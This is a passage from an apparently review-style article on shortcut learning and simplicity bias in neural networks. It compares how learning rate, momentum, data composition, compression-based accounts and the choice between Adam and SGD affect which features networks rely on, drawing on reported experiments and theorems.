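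The similar results for learning rate, batch size and momentum may reflect one effect. Momentum of β multiplies the long-run size of a step by about 1/(1 − β), so raising it from 0.1 to 0.99, as in these experiments, makes steps about 90 times larger. Smaller batches make each step noisier. Weight penalties also reduced reliance on the shortcut, but they can't be translated so simply into a change in step size, which makes it harder to attribute the bias to step size in particular. Still, the second view requires only that some ordinary setting reduce reliance on the shortcut across data sets, and several did.

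Ordinary tuning won't necessarily find such a setting, because a network can score well by using a shortcut when the validation data contain the same one as the training data. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), classifiers chosen for their validation accuracy still relied heavily on shortcuts, and in several cases their worst-group accuracy on new data was below 10%.

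### How a large learning rate could weaken a shortcut

Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to the size of the logits. Early in training, the network learns the shortcut at any learning rate, so it classifies most examples correctly but misclassifies those that contradict the shortcut. A high learning rate then makes the weights, and with them the logits, grow quickly. The network assigns very high probability to its wrong answers, and the loss on those examples soon outweighs the loss on all the others.

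The logistic loss gives the size of this effect. Suppose a share p of the examples contradicts the shortcut, and the network predicts from the shortcut alone with a logit of size k. Each contradicting example costs log(1 + e^k), which is close to k when k is large. Each of the others costs log(1 + e^−k), which is close to e^−k. The contradicting examples' share of the total loss is therefore

p log(1 + e^k) / [p log(1 + e^k) + (1 − p) log(1 + e^−k)]

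When 10% of the examples are contradicting examples, they account for about 32% of the loss at a logit of 1 and about 99% at a logit of 5. Barsbey and colleagues prove that, in general, the ratio of the loss from contradicting examples to the loss from the other examples grows in proportion to k e^(αk), where α is a positive constant.

However, training updates the weights using gradients, and an example's gradient with respect to the logit never exceeds 1, no matter how wrong the prediction is. The contradicting examples therefore make up a somewhat smaller share of the gradient than of the loss.

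| Size of the logit | Share of the loss | Share of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 23% |
| 2.2 | 71% | 50% |
| 5 | 99% | 94% |

The middle row shows the balance point, a logit of log 9 (about 2.2), where the 10% of examples that contradict the shortcut push its weight down exactly as hard as the other 90% push it up. If the network could use only the shortcut, training with small steps would settle there. A large step can carry the logit well past this point, and the next gradient then comes almost entirely from the examples on which the shortcut fails. Step size could matter for this reason, which fits the finding that the benefit comes early.

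The effect of that gradient is less clear, because the network can fit a contradicting example either by using the complex feature or by memorizing the example. Barsbey and colleagues argue that small learning rates allow the network to keep the shortcut and memorize the exceptions, while large updates repeatedly undo the parts of the network that depend on the shortcut. In a fully connected network trained on Colored MNIST at a high learning rate, they observed a unit's use of the colour build up and then drop after a large update. In a ResNet-18, nearly all the units that responded mainly to the digit early in training continued to do so, while units that responded mainly to the colour often did not.

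Their second proof supports only part of this argument. It divides the network into a part that uses the complex feature, a part that uses the shortcut and a remainder, and shows that the gradient on the shortcut part becomes far larger than the gradient on the complex part. But it assumes that the complex part has already settled on a correct rule, so it can explain how a network drops the shortcut but not how it learns the complex feature. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, the network learned XOR while other hidden units kept the shortcut, so a network can learn the complex feature without dropping the shortcut.

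*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) provides independent evidence for the memorization part. Kumar applied a fixed disturbance to the training inputs of fully trained networks. Predictions on contradicting examples flipped far more often than predictions on the others, as expected if the network had fitted each contradicting example separately instead of learning a general rule. Kumar then retrained with more weight on the fragile examples, which raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%. Kumar didn't compare learning rates, so the experiment can't confirm that larger ones prevent memorization.

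Another result gives a reason for doubt. Full-batch gradient descent often reaches the "edge of stability", where the sharpest curvature of the loss stays near 2/η (η is the learning rate) because higher curvature would make the steps unstable. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, trained a small network to tell automobiles from trucks until it reached this edge. They then continued training from the same weights, once at the original rate and once at half of it, and compared which training images each network learned faster for the same total distance travelled. Under cross-entropy, the higher rate sped up learning only for typical images that the researchers had given the wrong label.

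This agrees with Barsbey and colleagues on one point, because the gradient stayed large on the deliberately mislabelled images. But no general feature predicts a deliberately wrong label, so the network could only memorize those images. A higher learning rate can therefore speed up the fitting of exceptions without making the network learn anything more useful. With squared error as the loss, correctly labelled but unusual images also benefited, though only when they all differed from the typical image in the same direction. Examples that contradict a shortcut might meet that condition, since they all contradict the same one, but Kwag and colleagues did not test shortcuts. In their tests on cats and dogs, the images near the boundary between the classes benefited instead.

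The direct evidence for the mechanism is a correlation. Barsbey and colleagues recorded the peak share of the loss that came from contradicting examples during training, and networks with a higher peak had higher unbiased accuracy. The learning rate could affect both without either affecting the other. A stronger test would keep the logits small while keeping the learning rate high. Focal loss provides another test because it shifts weight to hard examples directly. It nearly matched the best learning rate on Colored MNIST (91.8% against 92.2%) but not on MNIST-CIFAR (40.4% against 47.5%), so the shift in weight may explain most of the effect on the first dataset but not on the second.

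Experiments on Colored MNIST and Double MNIST gave evidence against a rival explanation. Aahlad Puli and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that large learning rates help by keeping a network closer to a solution with equal margins on all examples. If so, the losses on contradicting and ordinary examples should be more alike at high rates, but they were less alike on both datasets. On Double MNIST, the average loss on ordinary examples was about 0.0095 times the loss on contradicting ones at a low rate, and 0.0000074 times at a high rate.

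### Why the learning rate did not help on the noisy slab data

The failed search by Shah and colleagues on the noisy slab data is the most direct evidence against the second view. The linear rule misclassified 5% of the examples, which is more than the share that contradicts the shortcut in Colored MNIST. The learning rates they tried weren't obviously too low either, since a rate of 0.3 with their highest momentum, 0.95, acts over many steps like a rate of 6.

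The position of the misclassified examples may explain the difference. In Colored MNIST, a misleading colour is as vivid as a correct one, so the network can be just as confident when it is wrong. In the noisy slab data, the examples that the linear rule gets wrong all lie within 0.1 of zero on a coordinate that runs from −1 to 1, so the network probably has low confidence on them. This is an inference, since Shah and colleagues did not measure confidence on these examples.

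A rough calculation supports this. If the logit is a times the linear coordinate, the logistic loss is lowest when a is about 18. The correctly classified examples outside the noisy band then have logits between 1.8 and 18, while the misclassified examples have logits between 0 and 1.8, with an average of 0.9. The misclassified examples also have little influence on a, because an example's effect on a is proportional to its coordinate. Their coordinates average only 0.05, compared with 1 for a shortcut that is always at full strength. If a large step made a too big, the misclassified examples would push it back only weakly.

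However, the same calculation casts doubt on loss share as the explanation. At a = 18, the misclassified examples already carry about 70% of the loss. If 5% of examples contradicted a shortcut of constant strength, they would carry about 75% at the corresponding balance point, which is nearly the same. If the position of the examples does explain the failure, it must be because they can't make the network stop using the linear coordinate, not because they contribute too little to the loss. Spreading the misclassified examples along the whole coordinate and repeating the search would test this. If the networks still didn't use the slabs, the better explanation would be that seven bands are hard to learn from so few informative examples.

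### Training without contradicting examples

The mechanism proposed by Barsbey and colleagues cannot operate on fully redundant data, because it requires examples that contradict the shortcut. When p is zero, those examples' share of the loss is zero at every logit. Larger logits then only weaken the remaining signal, so a high learning rate should, if anything, bring on gradient starvation sooner. Neither group's experiments settle whether it does, because Barsbey and colleagues included contradicting examples in all their shortcut data, and Shah and colleagues searched over learning rates only on the noisy data.

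*A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) summarizes earlier work showing that, when a linear rule can separate the classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss brings a linear classifier to the same maximum-margin direction at every constant step size. The learning rate then affects training speed but not which features the classifier uses. The corresponding theorems for neural networks mostly assume steps small enough that the loss falls every time, so they don't cover larger steps.

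Two older theories describe other ways the learning rate could matter, and neither depends on contradicting examples. In 2019, Li and colleagues studied data with two patterns. A single cut separates the classes on the first pattern, but that pattern is noisy and takes many examples to learn. The second has almost no noise, but its classes alternate along a line (−1, +1, −1), much like a three-band slab. Some examples contain only one pattern, and the rest contain both, which always agree.

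They proved that a network trained at a small learning rate learns the banded pattern first and then ignores the linear one wherever both are present. At a large rate, the steps vary too randomly for the network to hold the precise arrangement of hidden units that the bands require. It therefore learns the linear pattern first, from all the examples that contain it, and learns the bands after the rate drops. The network that started at a large rate eventually makes fewer errors because it learns both patterns well.

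Their experiment used CIFAR-10 images with a small added patch that also indicated the class. About 64% of the images contained both a photograph and a patch, 16% only a patch and 20% only a photograph. At a small learning rate, the network learned to use the patch almost immediately, and its accuracy on clean photographs was 70%, compared with 83% when trained on the full set of ordinary images. At a large learning rate, it did not use the patch until the rate dropped.

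A large learning rate reduced reliance on a shortcut here too, but this shortcut was the more complex feature, since its boundary needed more linear pieces. The network therefore favoured the complex feature at the small rate and the simple one at the large rate. This conflicts with the idea that large learning rates generally weaken simplicity bias. They may instead reduce reliance on whichever pattern the network could fit fastest with small, precise steps, which need not be the simplest.

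The second theory covers a case closer to full redundancy. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates*, analysed a small convolutional network trained with squared error, which penalizes outputs both above and below the target. In their simplest case, the only training example contains a strong feature and a weak one, so no other example contradicts either feature. With a small learning rate, the network fits the example using the strong feature, and the weights on the weak feature stay about as small as they began. With a larger rate, the output keeps swinging above and below the target, and the weights on the weak feature grow.

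The weak feature's weight grows because the output swings further below the target than above it. Suppose the strong feature has a single weight w, the output is w² and the target is 1. Each update to w is proportional to the error multiplied by w. If w alternates between 1.1 and about 0.85, the output is first 0.21 too high and then 0.27 too low. The two updates to w cancel because the smaller error occurs when w is larger. The weak feature's weight hardly changes within a cycle, so the errors don't cancel for it. They leave a net upward push of 0.06 in each cycle, and these pushes add up until the network has learned the weak feature.

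Lu and colleagues proved the same for many examples, a small share of which lack the strong feature, and confirmed it in a simulation with 16 examples and learning rates of 0.1 and 1.2. They assumed that the output keeps oscillating by at least a fixed amount and didn't derive this from the learning rate alone. In their theory, "weak" also means smaller in magnitude. Both features follow a linear rule, so the result doesn't show that oscillation would help a network learn a slab or the shape of a vehicle.

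The argument also depends on errors that change sign, but under the logistic loss, making a correct prediction more confident always lowers the loss. On fully redundant data, once the shortcut classifies every example correctly, there is therefore no target to overshoot. A step large enough to make some predictions briefly wrong would restore the gradient, but the network could correct those errors by relearning the shortcut.

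## The view that the data decide which settings help

When Shah and colleagues trained networks on fully redundant data, every network relied on the simplest feature, whether it was trained with SGD or Adam. Vasudeva and colleagues compared the same two optimizers on data where the simple feature only partly predicted the label, and found that networks trained with Adam used the complex feature more. On the third view, both results are expected, because the effect of a training setting depends on how well each feature predicts the label, how easily the network can extract it and how often the training examples contradict it.

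### Learning as two-part compression

Marty and colleagues give this view its most precise form. Imagine sending the labels of a training set to someone who already has the inputs. One way is to describe a rule that predicts the labels, then send whatever extra information the receiver needs to correct the rule's predictions. The length of the whole message, in bits, is

cost of the rule + N × average cost per label

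where N is the number of examples. If the rule gives the true label a probability of p, that label costs −log₂ p bits. A confident, correct prediction costs almost nothing and a coin flip costs one bit. Marty and colleagues propose that a trained network ends up with the rule that makes the total shortest.

The cost of the rule is fixed, while the cost of the labels grows with N. With few examples a cheap, inaccurate rule gives the shorter message, and with many examples an expensive, accurate one does. The switch comes at

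N = extra cost of the complex rule / bits it saves per label

If a shortcut gives the right label 90% of the time, encoding the correct labels with its help takes 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1), or about 0.47 bits per example. A perfect rule that takes 500 more bits to describe than the shortcut gives a shorter total description after about 1,070 examples. The table repeats the calculation for more accurate shortcuts.

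| Accuracy of the shortcut | Bits per label | Examples needed before the perfect rule pays off | Contradicting examples among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.47 | 1,070 | 107 |
| 99% | 0.081 | 6,190 | 62 |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | 43,800 | 44 |
| 100% | 0 | Never | 0 |

The last row covers fully redundant data, on which the shortcut makes no errors. A more complex rule therefore can't reduce errors, however many examples the network sees. A training setting could then change the outcome only by making the complex rule simpler for the network than the shortcut.

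The same arithmetic applies to the failed search by Shah and colleagues on the noisy slab data. A slab rule could save about one bit on each of the roughly 4,000 training examples in the uninformative band. If a network needs over 4,000 more bits to encode a seven-band slab than a linear threshold, ignoring the slab gives the shorter message. Measuring that difference would show whether compression can explain the failed search.

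### Predicting when a network switches features

Marty and colleagues tested their theory on networks that classified images of handwritten digits as "5 or more" or "less than 5". Each digit was red or green, and each image came from one of two "environments". Red meant "5 or more" in one environment and "less than 5" in the other. In some versions, a column of pixels at the edge of the image held a watermark that identified the environment. Colour alone was an easy shortcut whenever one environment was more common. A network could work out the label exactly from colour and watermark together, but only if it had memorized which watermarks belonged to which environment.

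To predict the switch points, they first measured how hard each rule is for a network to learn. They shuffled every feature but one, trained networks on larger and larger samples of the shuffled data, and added up how much worse the networks trained on smaller samples predicted new labels than the one trained on the largest. A rule that a network can learn from few examples has a low total. They then trained networks on the original data at many sample sizes and noted the size at which shuffling one feature began to hurt accuracy more than shuffling the other.

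In one version, colour agreed with the label 75% of the time and the digit always did. Networks relied on colour when trained on small samples and on the digit when trained on larger ones. In another version, colour alone did not predict the label, the digit gave the wrong label 15% of the time, and each environment had 50 watermarks. The networks relied on the digit at intermediate sample sizes and on the watermarks when they had more data. With less data, the bias towards simple rules had kept them from relying on the watermarks, which would fail in a new environment.

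The networks switched to the digit earlier when the colour was less reliable, while adding watermarks delayed the switch to the watermarks. Across all versions, the predicted and observed switch points were close to equal, with a correlation of 0.976. The theory was less accurate about how the networks switched. It covers only rules that use separate sets of features, so it predicts an abrupt change, but the networks changed gradually and used both features for a while.

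These experiments all used one kind of network with two hidden layers, trained with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001. They are good evidence that the data determine which feature the network relies on under a given training regime. They did not test whether the data also determine which regime works best.

### Predictivity and availability

The difficulty of a rule combines everything that makes a feature hard to learn. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at what makes a feature easy to learn. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, the probability that its sign matches the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it from the input. In most of their synthetic data, they changed availability by multiplying a feature by a constant before mixing it into the 100 input numbers.

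After this multiplication, both features still need only a single threshold, so they are equally simple by the measure that Shah and colleagues use. If a network prefers the larger one, simplicity in that sense can't be the reason.

When two features are both imperfect, even the best possible classifier gives some weight to each. Hermann and colleagues measured how much more a network's decisions followed the shortcut than the core feature, then subtracted the same quantity for a statistically optimal classifier. This score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no excess reliance on the shortcut. The core feature's accuracy was fixed at 90%. Networks favoured an equally predictive shortcut when it was more available, and favoured a less predictive one when it was amplified enough. One such network scored 0.53. A shortcut that was right 85% of the time produced a clear bias when it was 64 times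 as large as the core feature.

For a very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, they derived an approximate formula for this trade-off. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of

a × μ

where a is the amplification and μ is the distance of each class average from zero, in standard deviations. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to a μ of 1.28 and a predictivity of 85% to 1.04, so the weaker feature should gain the upper hand once it is about 1.24 times as large. The formula gives the direction of the bias but not its size. In a linear network, the same analysis finds no preference for the larger feature. Availability is thus partly a property of the network, which makes it hard to say that the data alone decide anything.

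The pattern also held in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and a ResNet-18 favoured the shape that covered more pixels even when it was less predictive. They also made the background increasingly predictive in versions of Waterbirds where the bird predicted 99% of labels. As they did, accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell much further than an optimal classifier's would have. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of the background or turning the background grey all restored some of the accuracy.

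In Waterbirds, the background's size therefore explains networks' reliance on it better than its simplicity does. Hermann and colleagues also found that pretraining on ImageNet can change how available a feature is. This may be why Kirichenko and colleagues' pretrained networks relied just as heavily on the bird.

### When the intended feature is the easy one

Experiments on language give more direct evidence that prior training matters. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) measured how easily a model could extract a feature and compared this with the share of training examples that contradicted the shortcut. Their measure relied on the same kind of coding scheme that Marty and colleagues later used.

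The first experiments used a small network and sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was whether a sequence contained the number 2, which took about 370 bits to learn. When the true rule was whether the sequence contained the number 1, which took 290 bits, the network adopted it once only 0.1% of the training examples contradicted the shortcut. When the true rule was whether the first and last numbers matched, which took about 398,000 bits, the network failed to adopt it even when a large share of the examples contradicted the shortcut. This failure is what one would expect from compression, because the training set's 200,000 yes-or-no labels could be sent without any rule in 200,000 bits, fewer than the matching rule took.

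Lovering and colleagues then trained existing language models to recognize grammatical sentences, using 20 pairs of a true rule and a shortcut. For each pair, they found the smallest share of training examples that had to contradict the shortcut for the model to become almost perfect. This share was generally smaller when the true rule was easier to extract relative to the shortcut, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. They note that these correlations do not establish that ease of extraction causes a model to use a feature.

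When the true rule was easier for the models than the shortcut, they used it even when the data were fully redundant, with no training example contradicting the shortcut. The models still followed the easier feature, but pretraining had changed which feature was easier. The slab-trained networks of Shah and colleagues may show a weaker form of this effect, since they kept some of their reliance on slabs after a linear coordinate became available.

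### The same features with different labels

In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, Du (2023) kept the features and the training regime fixed and changed only what the label depended on. Each training example combined a handwritten digit with a CIFAR-10 picture, and the label was the object in the picture. The digit 1 appeared with automobiles and cats, and the digit 2 with dogs and trucks. The digit narrowed the four possible labels to two, and the network needed the picture to choose between them.

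Du then tested a ResNet-18 on every combination of digit and picture. The network classified 99.73% of the images with a 1 as automobiles or cats, whatever the picture showed. When a 1 appeared with a picture of a dog, it classified the image as a cat 99.00% of the time. The network used the digit to select a pair of labels and the picture to choose between them.

In a second data set, the label was the digit, and the picture only narrowed the options to two. The same architecture with the same SGD settings now reached 99.24% accuracy on all combinations, so the picture hardly affected its answers. In these two data sets, then, the bias was extreme only when the simple feature fully determined the label. Du points out that this is compatible with the findings of Shah and colleagues, whose simplest feature predicted every label.

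In the first data set, the picture alone also determined the label, so the network could have ignored the digit and learned to recognize all four objects. Combining the two features was probably easier. Given the digit, the network only had to tell either an automobile from a cat or a dog from a truck, which it could do by separating vehicles from animals, without learning to tell a cat from a dog.

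The measurements of encoding fit this explanation. On test images with unrelated digits, the network identified the exact object in only 49.24% of the pictures, but it correctly classified 96.83% as vehicles or animals. Retraining the last layer on the full range of combinations raised exact accuracy to 68.12%, compared with 87.75% for a network trained on pictures alone. Du suggests that the intermediate layers may have lost information about the objects. It is equally possible that the network never learned the finer distinctions, since the training labels didn't require them.

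### Low-frequency shortcuts in texture images

These data sets are all artificial or partly artificial. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied photographs of tissue samples, fabrics and ground surfaces, whose class depends mostly on fine texture. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies carrying gradual changes such as shading and high frequencies carrying fine detail. Şirin and colleagues removed the lowest frequencies from both the training and the test images and trained new networks on the filtered images.

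The same intervention raised accuracy on ordinary test images by up to 10% for the texture data but by only 0.6% for CIFAR-10, where the shape of the object matters more. The CIFAR-10 gain was not much larger than the variation between runs.

They also compared it with changes to the training settings by training a ResNet-50 on the ground surfaces with twelve combinations of optimizer, learning rate, momentum, weight decay and schedule.

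| Training and test images | Lowest accuracy of the 12 settings | Highest accuracy of the 12 settings |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66.6% | 71.3% |
| Without the lowest frequency | 73.8% | 78.0% |

The worst setting on the altered images did better than the best setting on the complete ones. For this network, one small change to the data mattered more than any of the changes in training.

The results were different for a vision transformer, whose accuracy on the complete images ranged from 34.6% to 64.4% across six settings. Removing the lowest frequency raised the average only from 57.5% to 60.7%. Some of the low scores may come from training that went badly, but they make it hard to conclude that settings matter little on texture data in general.

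It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from removing a shortcut. The lowest frequency is the average brightness of each colour channel. Removing it reduces differences in lighting between photographs, which could help a network even if it had never used brightness to predict the class. Accuracy on foggy images improved by up to 40%, but fog mostly affects low frequencies, so removing them also removed much of the fog. Şirin and colleagues also removed one frequency at a time from the test images alone, and accuracy fell most for the lowest ones. This is better evidence that the networks relied on low frequencies, although a network might also do badly because it had never seen images without their usual brightness.

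### Whether compression describes gradient descent

An obvious objection to the compression account is that gradient descent doesn't compare every possible rule and pick the one with the shortest total length, as the account's ideal learner does.

On the XOR data of LaBonte and Muthukumar, SGD can need far more examples than an ideal learner to abandon a shortcut. With 100 inputs, naming the pair that determines the label takes about 12 bits, and naming the shortcut takes about 7. If a tenth of the examples contradict the shortcut, an ideal learner should switch to XOR after about a dozen examples, far fewer than SGD needs. In their theorem, almost no examples contradict the shortcut, and SGD follows it even with enough data to learn XOR in isolation.

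The reply is that Marty and colleagues measure the complexity of each rule on the network itself, with its own architecture, optimizer and initialization, rather than for an ideal learner. XOR may take only 12 bits to write down, but its measured complexity is high because SGD needs many examples to learn it. Using measured complexity also makes the theorem less surprising. XOR saves a full bit per label in isolation but only the small remainder when an accurate shortcut is available, so the network should need more data before it switches to XOR.

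The compression account also roughly matches LaBonte and Muthukumar's simplified model mathematically. As the share of contradicting examples falls from 10% to 0.1%, the growth rate of the XOR weight in their model falls from 0.40 to 0.014, and the saving per label in the compression account falls from 0.47 to 0.011 bits. When this share, λ, is small, both quantities are roughly proportional to λ log(1/λ). The match suggests that contradicting examples have the same effect in both accounts, but it doesn't prove that SGD compresses its data, because it compares a learning speed with a saving per label.

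If a rule counts as simple because a network learns it quickly, this reply brings the theory close to the circularity in Qiu and colleagues' definition of complexity. The theory would be empty if its measure of simplicity only restated which feature had won. But Marty and colleagues measured each feature separately and then predicted the outcome when the features competed, and that prediction could have been wrong.

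The amount of data can't fully explain the bias either. In one version of the theorem, LaBonte and Muthukumar use batches so large that the network sees far more examples than it would need to learn XOR alone, yet it still relies on the shortcut rather than XOR within the training time that the theorem covers. They suspect that the very small initial weights in this version slow the learning of XOR even further.

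Training settings also matter if they change the measured number of bits each rule requires. Suppose a better optimizer reduces the extra bits required by the perfect rule in the earlier example from 500 to 400. The network would then switch from a shortcut that is right 90% of the time to the perfect rule after about 850 examples instead of 1,070. With 950 training examples, changing the optimizer would change which feature the network uses. It would make no difference with 500 or 5,000 examples, or with any amount of fully redundant data. Two groups could therefore test the same optimizer on data sets of different sizes and reach opposite conclusions. Repeating the digit experiments with several optimizers and learning rates would show whether the switch points move this way.

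## Does Adam learn harder features than SGD?

In 2025, Vasudeva and colleagues argued that Adam makes networks rely more on complex features than SGD does. This appears to conflict with the slab results of Shah and colleagues, and other comparisons have had mixed results.

### The Adam update and sign descent

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight: m, the average of recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. At each step it changes the weight by

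−η × m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a weight's gradient has stayed at 0.9, then m and √v are both 0.9 and the weight moves by η. If the gradient has stayed at 0.1, the weight also moves by η. Without any memory of earlier steps, m is the current gradient and √v is its size, so only the sign is left. This limiting case is called sign descent, and Adam's first step always matches it.

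Suppose the gradient is 0.9 along the simple feature and 0.1 along the complex one. SGD moves about 6 degrees off the simple axis. Sign descent moves at 45 degrees, so both features grow equally fast.

Real Adam can lose this advantage in two ways, the first of which is gradient noise. If the complex feature's gradient averages 0.1 but varies between batches with a standard deviation of 1, then √v is about 1 and its weight moves by only about a tenth of η per step. If the simple feature's gradient is steady, Adam's direction is again about 6 degrees off the simple axis. In simulations by Vasudeva and colleagues, Adam similarly learned a less curved boundary from batches of 50 examples than from the full data.

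The other is the choice of coordinates. If we rotate the two axes by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes roughly (0.57, 0.71). Both signs are positive, so sign descent takes a step of (1, 1) in the rotated coordinates, which points exactly along the simple feature. SGD takes the same path before and after the rotation. Sign descent therefore favours the complex feature only if the two features act on separate weights.

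### Theorems for three clusters

Vasudeva and colleagues proved a difference between the two methods for three clusters of points in a plane. Class −1 is one cluster on the left of the horizontal axis, and class +1 is two clusters on the right, one above the axis and one below. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the clusters overlap, and the best boundary bends around the left-hand cluster. On the vertical coordinate, the gradient contributions from the two halves of class +1 nearly cancel, as they do on the slab in Shah and colleagues' theorem. Sign descent still takes a full step in the direction of whatever remains.

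Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, every hidden unit ends up aligned with the horizontal axis, so the boundary is a straight line. Under sign descent, half of the units point left and about a quarter point along each of the two rightward diagonals. Together they assign a point to class +1 when

3x₁ + |x₂| > 0

where x₁ is the horizontal coordinate and x₂ the vertical one. For suitable cluster positions, this bent boundary makes fewer errors than the straight one. The gain is small, though. In simulations, Adam's test accuracy was about 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points above that of gradient descent.

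The theorems assume that only the first layer is trained and that each gradient is an average over unlimited data. The result for sign descent also assumes small initial weights. The most important assumption is the linear loss, −yz, where y is the label and z the logit. The gradient of this loss with respect to the logit has the same size for every example, however well the network already classifies it, so gradient starvation cannot occur. The theorems therefore show the relative weight each method gives the features, but not whether the complex feature still gets a training signal once the simple one classifies the data. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem avoids the linear loss but covers only SGD. However, Vasudeva and colleagues saw the same contrast between straight and bent boundaries in simulations with the logistic loss and 5,000 examples.

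Another of their theorems includes Adam's running averages but treats each cluster as a single point. Here gradient descent also learns a partly bent boundary, but the share of hidden units that use the vertical coordinate is exactly twice as large under Adam (for example, 30% against 15% in one layout). In this case, networks trained with either optimizer use the complex feature, and those trained with Adam use it more.

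### Adam late in training

Adam's resemblance to sign descent may not last. *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) analyses training after a network classifies every training example correctly and its loss falls towards zero. With a constant learning rate and more than two layers, the gradients shrink so quickly that older, larger gradients dominate v. The relative sizes of v across the weights then stop changing, and Adam acts like gradient descent with a separate, fixed scale for each weight that depends on the history of the run.

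If the learning rate falls fast enough, Adam continues to resemble sign descent and favours a large margin relative to the largest single weight. Gradient descent favours a large margin relative to the root of the summed squared weights. In a linear classifier with a strong feature of size 1 and a weak one of size 0.1, gradient descent favours weights in the ratio 1 to 0.1, so the weak feature supplies about 1% of the logit. Adam favours equal weights, so the weak feature supplies about 9%.

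Gronich and Vardi assume full-batch training in continuous time with ε set to zero. They also cite a 2024 result by Shuo Xie and Zhiyuan Li on AdamW, the version of Adam that shrinks the weights separately from the gradient step. If AdamW converges, it converges to a point that meets the conditions for the lowest loss under a cap on the largest weight. This suggests a similar tolerance for weak features, but it doesn't show that a network will learn a complex one. Vasudeva and colleagues note that in a version of the three clusters without overlap, the straight and bent boundaries both satisfy the necessary conditions for either kind of margin, so this theory doesn't determine which one training will reach.

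### Experiments with shortcuts

In the coloured-patch experiment of Vasudeva and colleagues, the task is to tell 0 from 1 and 2. With the colours reversed, accuracy was 86% after training with Adam and 66.6% after training with SGD. A linear classifier agreed with the Adam network on 84% of the test images and with the SGD network on 95.5%.

The training data were fully redundant, so this is evidence that the optimizer can change how much a network relies on each feature without any contradicting examples. The result is not extreme simplicity bias, though, because a network that used only the patch would score 0%. The digit also may not have been much more complex than the patch. A linear classifier that agrees with the SGD network on 95.5% of images must score at least 62%, so it can't be relying on the patch alone. The SGD network's score of 66.6% is also hard to interpret, because if the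 three digits were equally common in the test, a network that always answered "1 or 2" would score 66.7%.

MNIST-CIFAR pairs a simple feature with a clearly harder one. The table gives the worst-group accuracy and decoded worst-group accuracy that Vasudeva and colleagues measured, averaged over five runs.

| Network | Contradicting examples | SGD | Adam | SGD, decoded | Adam, decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
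| ResNet-18 | 5% | 0.8% | 14.2% | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| ResNet-34 | 5% | 0.2% | 9.6% | 59.3% | 82.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 60.4% | 71.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 47.6% | 69.1% |

The best accuracy without decoding was 14.2%, which still means heavy reliance on the shortcut. Because there are only two classes, the network gave the answer that the digit indicated on about 86% of the images in that group. When only 1% of the training examples contradicted the digit, networks trained with Adam no longer relied less on the shortcut than SGD networks, though they still encoded the harder features better. Adam thus had a much clearer effect on what the networks encoded than on what they used.

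Vasudeva and colleagues also used the Boolean data of Qiu and colleagues, in which each example has 50 inputs of +1 or −1. The complex feature is the sign of x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₈, and the shortcut is one other input that agrees with it in 90% of examples. At similar training loss, test accuracy was 97.9% with Adam and 89.6% with SGD, which is about what the shortcut alone would give. The correlation between the decoded and the true complex feature was 0.87 with Adam and 0.51 with SGD. The Adam networks learned the shortcut early and later lost much of it, which made it harder to decode.

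The size of this gap depended on how the weights were initialized. With a common uniform initialization, the correlations were 0.84 for Adam and 0.75 for SGD, a gap of 0.09 instead of 0.36. When the complex feature was built from nine inputs instead of eight, the gap with the same initialization was 0.47.

The remaining tests used pretrained networks on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text tasks. In MultiNLI, a model classifies how one sentence relates to another, and negation words are a shortcut for "contradiction". In CivilComments, it detects toxic comments, and mentions of demographic groups are the shortcut. The table gives worst-group accuracy and its variation over four runs.

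| Data | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.0 ± 0.9% | 73.4 ± 2.6% |
| CelebA | 67.6 ± 3.1% | 68.2 ± 2.7% |
| MultiNLI | 54.4 ± 1.6% | 67.2 ± 1.9% |
| CivilComments | 43.7 ± 4.2% | 69.6 ± 2.2% |

The differences on the two image sets are within the noise, although Vasudeva and colleagues present Adam as better on all four datasets. The text results are much stronger. On MultiNLI, SGD did far worse on the hardest group even though average accuracy was almost the same with both optimizers (80.2% and 81.8%). On CivilComments, SGD did worse on average too, by 11 points, so it may simply have trained poorly.

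### Why Adam made no difference on the slab data

The slab experiment of Shah and colleagues differed from the later ones in several ways at once.

| | Slab data | Coloured patch | MNIST-CIFAR | Boolean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting examples | None | None | 1% or 5% | 10% |
| Location of the features | Mixed across all inputs | Separate pixels | Separate halves of the image | Separate inputs |
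| Measure | Shuffling | Reversal | Worst-group and decoded accuracy | Test accuracy and decoding |
| End of training | Loss of 0.01 or 500 epochs | Loss of 0.005 | Convergence or 500 epochs | 80,000 epochs |

Redundancy and the choice of measure could together explain why the slab results differ from those on MNIST-CIFAR. Adam's effect on reliance had already disappeared when 1% of examples contradicted the shortcut, so its absence at 0% is unsurprising. Shah and colleagues didn't measure encoding, so they would have missed any improvement Adam made in how the networks encoded the slabs.

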